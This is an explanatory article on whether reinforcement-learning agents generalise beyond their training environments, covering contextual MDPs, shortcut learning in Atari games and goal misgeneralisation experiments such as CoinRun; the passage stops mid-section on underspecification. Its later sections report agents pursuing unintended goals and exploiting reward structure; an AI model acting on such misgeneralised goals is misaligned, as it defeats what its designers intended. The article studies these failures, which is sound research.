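# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained in fixed simulated environments generalise to new ones?

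## What does it mean for a trained agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The system it acts in is called its environment, and is usually a simulator, such as a video game, a physics engine or a model of a computer network. Engineers favour simulators because training often takes millions of steps, and mistakes with a real robot or a live network waste time and may do damage. They often then want to use the agent elsewhere. An agent generalises when it performs well in environments that differ from the ones it trained in.

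Many trained agents do not generalise to new environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites several experiments in which agents did badly after slight changes to their training environment, and often failed when only the random seed that sets up the environment was new. A maze can illustrate the few definitions needed to describe such failures precisely.

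### One maze

For a robot in a maze on a square grid, the state of the environment is the cell in which the robot stands. The agent, here the robot's controller, picks one of four actions: north, south, east or west. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward, which might be −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the exit. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has almost the same example, with a reward of −1 for every step before escape, so the quickest route also earns the most reward.

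One trip from entrance to exit is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is the return. If the shortest route has ten steps, the best possible return is 100 − 10 = 90. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

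The Markov decision process (MDP) combines these parts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Transitions and rewards can be written together as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a. The process is Markovian if these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which requires the designer to include everything relevant in the state. If a locked door stands between the robot and the exit, for example, the state must record whether the robot has the key as well as which cell it is in.

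Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image of the nearest walls, and not the full state. The problem is then a partially observable MDP. Two junctions in different parts of the maze may look alike, so a policy with a memory of earlier steps can do better than one without.

In an older and weaker sense, an agent generalises within a single MDP if it acts well in unvisited states of the same maze. Researchers often tested for no more than this. On two long-standard benchmarks, Atari video games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, they scored each agent in the same environment it had trained in. Under that kind of test, an agent could get full marks in the maze by memorising a list of ten moves.

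### Many mazes

We need a model of a whole family of mazes to ask whether an agent trained in one generalises to another. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) proposed a model for such families, with websites in mind. A visitor's behaviour depends on age, location or device, which stay the same but which the site may not know. The paper calls a hidden, static parameter like these the context.

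Kirk and colleagues build on a later version of the idea, in which every state has two parts, s′ and c. The part s′ changes from step to step, as the robot's cell does. The context c can change only between episodes. It may be the plan of the maze, the friction of the floor, or the number from which a program generates the level. Rewards, transitions, starting states and observations may all depend on c, but the set of actions stays the same. A distribution p(c) gives the frequency of each context. If c is fixed at one value, the contextual MDP is an ordinary MDP, representing a single level.

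An experimenter can train an agent on one set of contexts, C_train, and measure its return on another, C_test. Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, works this way. An algorithm builds each level from a random seed, a technique called procedural generation. In the standard protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, and its test score is its average return over the full range of levels, nearly all of which are new to it.

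The context may be visible to the agent or hidden from it. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, with context-aware policies, which also receive c. Biedenkapp would also extend "context" to things the agent influences, such as its battery charge. These change within an episode, so they do not count as context under the stricter definition.

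### The generalisation gap and the shortfall

The generalisation gap is the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts:

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Here π is the policy and R(π, C) is its expected return over the contexts in C. Suppose that the robot earns 90 in its training mazes and 40 in new ones. The gap is 50. It is tempting to put all 50 points down to the agent, but the new mazes may simply be longer. If their shortest routes have forty steps, no policy can earn more than 60 there. The robot took sixty steps and so fell 20 points short of the best possible result. That difference is the shortfall:

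shortfall(π) = best achievable return on C_test − R(π, C_test)

The other 30 points of the gap come from the harder mazes, and no improvement in the agent's ability to generalise would remove them.

A small gap can be just as misleading. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap near zero, because it does about equally badly everywhere. Easy test contexts can also hide a failure. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend return on the test contexts as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance when choosing between algorithms with similar test scores, or when a user most needs performance in use to stay close to performance in training. The shortfall would often be the most informative measure, but calculating it requires the best policy for the test contexts, which is easy to compute for a small maze and usually infeasible for a large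 game or a robot.

"Best achievable" also depends on whether the policy can see the context. Biedenkapp describes a toy problem with two contexts and two actions, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the action differs from the context. A policy that sees the context can always earn 1. If the contexts are equally common, a policy that does not see the context earns one half on average in both training and testing, whatever it does. Its gap between training and testing is therefore zero, while its shortfall is one half against the best policy that sees the context and zero against the best policy that does not.

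Perfect training performance does not guarantee generalisation either, even when the test contexts resemble the training ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through one window after another, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the enclosure. In a limited set of training zoos, the agent can learn to read every map perfectly, so training leads it to rely on the map. In new zoos it misreads some maps, and if it misreads more than one in twenty, it would have done better by looking through windows. The agent falls short even though its policy was optimal in every training zoo and the new maps contained the answer, because a limited sample of maps did not teach it to read maps in general.

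### Near and distant contexts

The zoos in that example all come from one distribution. Procgen's levels do too, and the 200 training levels are a random sample of them. Kirk and colleagues call this the IID ("independent and identically distributed") case. In the out-of-distribution case, the test contexts come from a different distribution than the training contexts.

How finely an experimenter can draw this line depends on the environment. Bare seeds have no order, so where levels come from seeds alone the experimenter can only decide how many to train on: a single one, a small set, or all of them except a few kept for the test. Training on all but a few checks for little more than memorisation. Environments with explicit settings allow more. Take mazes that vary in length and in the slipperiness of the floor:

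- A test maze calls for interpolation if both its values lie inside the region that training covered.
- If the long mazes of training all had dry floors, and slippery floors occurred only in short mazes, then a fairly long and fairly slippery maze puts familiar values together in an unfamiliar way. This is combinatorial interpolation.
- A floor more slippery than any in training calls for extrapolation, which grows harder as more settings leave their training range at once.

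Recent work often reports results separately for contexts near to and far from those seen in training. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses one set of contexts to test interpolation and another to test extrapolation. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), one policy races 100 unseen vehicles. The agent has direct information about the context only during training, and the test includes contexts outside the training distribution.

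Tests of generalisation also differ in whether the agent may keep learning in the new environment. Zero-shot transfer allows no further training there, while adaptation allows more training and measures how quickly the return recovers. A policy with a memory can adjust within an episode, for example by shortening its steps when it detects that the floor is slippery, but this still counts as zero-shot because the network's parameters do not change. Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot test on practical grounds, arguing that even an agent that will keep learning after deployment has to perform reasonably well at first, and that where the stakes are high each update may require another expensive round of verification.

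### What can change

A new environment can differ from the old one in several respects, and each corresponds to a different part of the MDP.

| What changes | Example in the maze | Part of the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Grey walls become red | Observation function |
| Layout | Walls, entrance or exit move | States and starting states |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery and the robot overshoots | Transition function |
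| Reward | A coin in the corner now pays 100 and the exit nothing | Reward function |
| Action interface | Each command takes effect one step late | Link between chosen and executed action |
| Other agents | A second robot blocks corridors | Usually the transition function |

Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 environments by the kinds of variation they offer. States, which include layout, vary in 42 of them, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19. This is largely because new colours or rearranged objects are easy to program, whereas adjustable physics has to be part of the simulator's design. There is therefore more evidence about generalisation to new appearances and layouts than to new rewards or dynamics.

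The last two rows of the table fit their scheme less well. A contextual MDP keeps the set of actions constant, so a robot with a new kind of limb falls outside it. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make some room for such changes by separating a policy's implementation, the mechanism that produces its actions, from the policy that learning optimises. Other agents can count as part of the dynamics, but the survey leaves them aside because the methods for dealing with them are quite different.

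An agent's success under one kind of change is weak evidence that it will succeed under another. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world and altered chosen components during the interaction. They also reviewed published benchmark results. The ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every change.

The size of a change also depends on what the agent receives as input. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, studied world models, which learn to predict the results of actions, in a grid world of four rooms. They trained each model in one room and tested its predictions in the others without further training. The rules of movement were the same in every room. When the input was the agent's global position and direction, prediction errors grew in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates were far outside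 the training range. Errors were much more stable when the input was distances to nearby obstacles, and models given both inputs fell in between. This is because every cell in a new room has unfamiliar coordinates, but the distances to obstacles are similar from one corner to another. The distance input is a favourable case, since it is designed to be insensitive to changes in location. The experiment measured prediction accuracy, not return.

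### Dataset bias

Researchers mainly describe failures to generalise as dataset bias, distribution shift, or a sim-to-real gap. These descriptions overlap but emphasise different causes.

Dataset bias, a term from computer vision, refers to regularities in training data that come from how people collected the data rather than from the task. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could only guess, and would be right about 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time. Some collections had more city streets and others more countryside, which could have helped the classifier, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test with only cut-out cars from five collections.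 The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The cars also differed between collections, with mostly side views in Caltech-101, for example, and racing cars in ImageNet.

Poor transfer accompanied these signatures. Classifiers trained to recognise pictures with cars averaged 53.4% in average precision, a standard measure, when tested on their own collection, and 27.5% on the others. The difficulty of the test can distort this gap. In the same experiment, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other collections, a negative gap, because two of those collections were much easier.

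In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three far larger collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp). After training on a million images from each, a modern neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%. As a control, they split a single collection at random into three pseudo-datasets. The network did no better than chance on new images from these, so in the real test it must have found differences between the collections.

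Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Accuracy stayed high when Liu and He blurred the images or changed their colours, and they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that the collections differ in the original size of their images, and that resizing them all to one format leaves marks that blurring does not remove. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they grouped the real images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. The texture result is stronger evidence for their objection than the 47% figure, which may understate the differences in content because groups formed without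 labels need not match the collections.

A neural network will use whatever regularity separates its training examples, and a fixed simulator is a very narrow dataset. It may contain one maze, drawn by one graphics program from one camera angle, with one value for friction. Torralba and Efros distinguish several sources of bias in image datasets, most of which have a counterpart in simulators. The designer's choice of levels is a selection bias. The fixed camera is a capture bias, like the habits of photographers. If the maze has no dead ends, the agent has seen too few of the other things a maze can contain, much as a car classifier may have seen too few kinds of things that are not cars. Any of these regularities can support a shortcut, which is a rule that earns reward in training by relying on a feature that may not go with success elsewhere.

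The comparison suggests training on broader data, and there is some support for this. Liu and He found that training on a mixture of six image collections gave the best average result across all six when the total number of images was held constant. But the comparison is incomplete because an agent's actions, unlike a classifier's labels, affect its later inputs. A wrong turn in a maze, for example, determines what the agent meets next.

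### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations encountered in training and those encountered in use. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples that people have usually collected before training starts. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data by acting, so the situations it encounters depend on its policy as well as its environment. Ghosh and colleagues use dᵖ(s), where the superscript p stands for the policy, for the share of time that a policy π spends in each state s, with later steps discounted. This distribution changes when the policy changes, even in a maze whose walls never move.

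One error can therefore carry an agent into states it has never seen. Suppose the robot has trained until it takes its ten-step route every time, and has hardly visited the western half of the maze for most of that training. Somebody then moves one wall, and the robot turns west there into a corridor that its training barely covered. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and may take it even further from familiar states. As a rough illustration, suppose each step carries a 1% risk of an error and any error leads to an unfamiliar state. The chance of still being in familiar states after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

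The effect is well known from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small deviations from the expert lead to states the expert rarely or never visited, where the policy is less accurate and so deviates more. For example, recordings of a good driver rarely show how to get back onto the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and tried it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner adds these examples to its training data for the next round. This requires a great deal of expert labour. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under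 Uncertainty* (2026) points to problems in which every label requires solving another hard optimisation problem.

Reinforcement learning already includes part of this remedy, since an agent trains on the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. However, it learns to recover from the mistakes it makes in its training environment. In zero-shot transfer, it gets no training on the mistakes it makes in the new environment.

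Distribution shift is the broadest of the three descriptions. It covers every row of the table and includes the loop between action and data that dataset bias leaves out. Its breadth also makes it vague. Wibowo and colleagues found that researchers apply the term to differences between trajectories, between the states that two policies visit, and between recorded and live data. Some of these differences arise even when the environment stays the same. For example, an agent trained on a fixed set of recordings can meet unfamiliar states merely because it acts differently from whoever made the recordings. The term therefore doesn't identify what changed or how the agent failed. After the same change of maze, one robot may wander lost while another goes straight to the wrong corner, but only the first can no longer navigate.

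### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance caused by differences between a simulator and the real system. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP to treat simulation and reality as two groups of contexts within one large family. The agent trains in the simulated group and is tested in the real one. Dynamics, observations and starting states generally differ between the groups, while the reward probably stays the same. The term refers to lost performance, whereas a distribution can shift without doing any harm. It does not identify which feature of the simulator caused the loss. It applies only when an agent trains in simulation and has to work in the real system, so it does not cover an agent that fails on the next level of the same game.

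## How do we know that agents learn shortcuts?

An agent may score poorly in a new environment because it learned a shortcut, or because the new environment is harder, as longer mazes are. The new environment may also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. A better experiment changes one feature that the agent may be relying on, without making the task harder. If the score still collapses, difficulty cannot explain it. Experimenters need evidence that the altered task is no harder, which they can get by having people play both versions or by training agents on the altered version from the start.

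### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest case is Pong, an Atari game modelled on table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues measured a correlation above 99% between the paddle's height and the ball's in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, without looking at the ball.

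Inspecting an agent whose decisions a person can read revealed a shortcut in Pong. The agent converts the screen into named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its actions with a decision tree. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal than the ball.

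To test the idea, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing. The readable agent and ordinary neural networks both fell to the level of random play. But removing an object also makes the picture unfamiliar, which alone might worsen a network's play. A second variant, Lazy Enemy, avoids this problem. The opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Everything stays on the screen and the opponent is, if anything, weaker, but its paddle stops tracking the ball just when the agent needs to predict the ball's path.

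In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested the lazy-opponent variant of Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

Because the agent was readable, Delfosse and colleagues could also delete the opponent from the list of objects it receives and train it again. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so the ball provides enough information to play without seeing the opponent.

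### What importance maps miss

An importance map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Engineers often use these maps to check that the output depends on the relevant parts of the image. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. Anyone relying on the maps would have concluded that the agents had not learned a shortcut.

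The maps were misleading because they show which pixels influence the network but not how it uses them. An agent that based its paddle's height on the opponent's paddle, and used the ball for something minor, could produce much the same map as an agent that tracked the ball. Maps can suggest which feature to alter, but only testing the agent in the altered game can show whether it depends on that feature.

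### HackAtari: making the games easier

HackAtari, the software behind the Lazy Enemy variant, changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for similar failures in many games. By then HackAtari offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most of them simplifications.

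The tests covered six algorithms that learn from screen pixels. Four of them (DQN, M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN) estimate the value of each possible action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust a policy directly. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game and was then tested on the variants without further training. There were 32 variants across 17 games, with one to four per game, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Every algorithm did significantly worse overall on the variants than on the original games. IMPALA held up best, and its average score on the variants was still above the level of expert human players.

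The table gives typical scores for two of the algorithms and for people, first in the original game and then in the variant.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
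| Frostbite | Ice floes are aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders | Shields sit three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

When the shields in Space Invaders were moved by three pixels, which people often do not notice, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Stopping the traffic makes the crossing trivial, but DQN went from 27 crossings to none.

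To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated how much of an agent's advantage over random play survived the change:

change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] ÷ |original score − random score on original|

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. Relative to that score, DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a change of −86%, while IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is only −10%. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people, and the other algorithms lost more. Bowling seems to be one of the ten, but it is a doubtful case. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, which counts as a loss only because the random player's listed score rose more, from 63 to 90.

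For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues picked variants on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. The figure of 10 in 15 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents learn shortcuts.

An agent's score can collapse in a modified game even if the agent hasn't learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. Agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch, so they lose their source of points when the monkeys are removed. The fault lies in the reward, because the agents learned the behaviour it favoured. *HackAtari* reports a retraining check in which PPO agents trained from the start on Kangaroo without dangers also scored 0, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. These agents had only 10 million frames of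 training and apparently never found the distant reward. A score of 0 on such a variant could therefore result from either a shortcut or a failure to explore.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the score of PPO agents fell from 2,312 to 456 when the maze changed, but agents trained on the new maze scored 2,228. The new maze was therefore about as easy to learn, and the original agents had probably memorised routes. This shows a failure to generalise but, unlike the Pong experiments, does not identify a single misleading cue.

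### Are people a fair comparison?

The people in the 2025 study practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. Each person played only one game. Blüml and colleagues report that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but they give the number as 134 when presenting the results. Scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and clearly in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

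The comparison is unfair to both agents and people. The agents had 200 million frames of practice, or over 900 hours at the console's 60 frames a second, while the people had a few minutes. But the people already knew that a parked car is harmless and that a red shirt doesn't change how a boxer fights, whereas the agents started from random parameters, without this knowledge. The results therefore cannot show that people learn better from the same experience.

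To test for shortcuts, people only have to show that the variants are no harder, and for this purpose the study's design matters more than their prior knowledge. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The participants were also beginners, so their scores had more room to rise than to fall. In Pong they averaged −15.2, whereas most of the agents started near the maximum. In Boxing the participants scored below a random player in the original game, so their stable score is very weak evidence about whether a change of colour makes skilled play harder.

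Agents retrained on the variant are a better control, because they start out knowing as little as the agents under test. *HackAtari* reports this control for nine variants. On seven of them, including Lazy Enemy and a version of Freeway in which all the cars are black, the retrained agents scored clearly higher than agents that had seen only the original game. In black-car Freeway, PPO's score dropped from 31.4 on the original game to 24.6 on the variant, but reached 32.7 after training on the variant. The evidence for shortcuts is strongest in Pong, where researchers identified a specific cue, disrupted it, and confirmed that an agent could play without it.

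### Agents that see objects instead of pixels

If colours mislead an agent, an obvious remedy is to hide them. Object-based agents receive either details of the objects on the screen, such as their types, sizes and positions, or simplified images called masks that show only where the objects are. Blüml and colleagues compared several of these agents with the pixel-based PPO agent.

In Boxing, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer turned red. An agent using binary masks, which show every object as a plain shape on an empty background, scored 96 before and after the change. Recolouring the boxer doesn't change its mask, so the policy receives almost the same input and chooses the same actions.

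Changes to the gameplay do alter the masks. When the two boxers switched positions, the binary-mask agent's score dropped to −65, while the pixel agent scored 57. With all the cars in Freeway stopped, the binary-mask agent went from 33 crossings to none. Describing a scene as objects removes misleading colours but keeps every regularity in where the objects are and how they move. One such regularity is the link between the ball and the paddle in Pong, and researchers first found that shortcut in an agent that received objects as input.

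The object-based agents still did better on the whole. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, the binary-mask agent scored 12 and the pixel agent scored −15. The readable decision-tree agents lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which sees only pixels, also kept most of its score in Pong, so pixel agents don't always learn the paddle shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's method of collecting and correcting its training data may help, but they did not test this.

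### Newer agents in Pong

More recent agents play Pong well after far less experience by learning a world model and practising inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five of them, and four scored between 17.7 and 20.8 in the real game. The researchers then froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. The new policies for those four agents scored between −21.0 and −9.6 in the real game.

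The frozen models made obvious mistakes. Balls vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or came off a paddle wrongly. These errors stayed hidden while each agent's own policy controlled the simulated game, and appeared when an independently trained policy took over. The models had apparently become accurate only around the situations their own agents produced.

This shows that an agent can score almost perfectly in Pong with a poor model of the ball. It does not test for the paddle shortcut, because Lu and colleagues did not change the opponent's behaviour. They also trained each agent only once.

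### CoinRun: capable agents with the wrong goal

Unlike the Pong agents, which lost the ability to play, some agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

One example is CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Researchers trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

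The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, so it had not simply memorised a sequence of moves. Because the obstacles varied, it had learned to handle new ones. But in every level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so training did not favour the first rule over the second.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and randomising a larger share helped further. This shows that the network could recognise a coin and navigate to it, so the original failure was not due to a lack of either ability.

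### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs from left to right will sometimes hit a coin by chance, so the share of coins it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it. Agents that had trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

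Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. The same agent earned nearly the same average reward whether the coins were visible or invisible. This is a good control because the agent's skill at avoiding enemies is the same in both conditions. Modest variety in training also improved their agents, which learned to collect coins anywhere in a level when the training coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20%.

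In a later replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin at the far right and compared it with a different baseline, a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped. Over 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected 59.13% of the coins and the program 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it need not mean that the agent was seeking coins. The program had not learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it died or got stuck more often and passed fewer coins. In one recorded level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

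Armstrong and colleagues also raised the figure to 71.70% with a proprietary method. The method compares images from training with unlabelled images from the new levels and produces two guesses about what the reward is for. A person picks the right guess, and the agent then trains on the new levels using it as the reward. Because the method involves further training and human help, the result is not zero-shot transfer.

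### Mazes, keys and other misleading goals

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games. In the first, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety helped less here than in CoinRun, so the 2% result does not hold for every game. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

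In the second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Neither choice is wrong by the training reward, because the target had always been both yellow and a line. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek the shape. The experiment mainly shows that the network's own tendencies determine which feature it follows when training does not distinguish between them.

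The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key, while keys earned nothing by themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying.

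Shah and colleagues added several examples in which a different kind of change exposes the problem:

- In one grid world, apples earn points and shields protect the agent from monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around it. In episodes of 200 steps it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this.
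- In another, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. As it became skilled it cut down nearly all of them, and had a long spell of almost no reward before it learned restraint. Its own progress had created the new situation.
- Gopher, a language model, saw ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" No reinforcement learning was involved.

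Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most of these experiments were designed to produce a failure, so the results show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, not how common it is. In one of their examples, however, the failure arose without being designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often with a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did much worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included the penalties it was receiving, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

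More recent work suggests that randomly varying the training environment does not fully prevent agents from learning shortcuts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduced the failure in procedurally generated grid worlds with domain randomisation, which trains an agent across many randomly varied versions of an environment. If levels that expose a wrong goal are rare, a policy with that goal can still have a high average return. Methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

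### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

The CoinRun agent runs to the right, but this does not prove that its network contains anything like an aim. Shah and colleagues use the word "goal" in a purely behavioural sense. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the agent performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not its network represents the goal internally. They also require that the agent be able to do the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little extra training would let it succeed.

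Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test, which asks whether the agent's path τ through the environment looks like the pursuit of some reward:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the candidate rewards R

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each candidate R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ. Similarly, p_dev(τ) is the probability of that path under arbitrary rules that link observations to actions without any aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the return is low in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

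In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location was goal-directed. For an agent that got lost when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the candidate goals were the squares of the grid. They note that in large environments, sensible candidates are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes impossible.

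In practice, it is hard to identify an agent's goal because several goals can fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. Every time the agent reached the wall (n = 114), it went through and kept going right, which suggests the wall was not its goal.

In the same experiment, the policy and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single goal describes the whole system. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Importance maps had been inconclusive on this point, since they highlighted the wall strongly and the coin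 occasionally.

The choice of description also affects how we classify a failure. Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure a misaligned goal, because the agent learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. But if we judge the agent by whether it returns the ball, it lost its skill, and the failure is one of capability. Under either description, we would expect the agent to miss when the opponent's paddle stops moving, and the evidence for the shortcut does not depend on which one is right.

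## Why does training in a fixed environment favour shortcuts?

Training raises a policy's return in the training environment, whatever rule the policy follows to get it. The CoinRun agents that learned to run right rather than go to the coin earned full reward throughout training, so nothing in training corrected them. Several causes make such shortcuts likely, and more than one can affect the same agent. The evidence for these causes ranges from controlled experiments to little more than a plausible argument.

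### Rules that earn the same reward

Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, choose the same actions in every situation that arises in the training levels. Then

R(π₁, C_train) = R(π₂, C_train)

and an algorithm that judges policies by their training return has no basis for preferring either. Longer training does not help, and neither does a reward function that expresses exactly what the designer wanted. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification: several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

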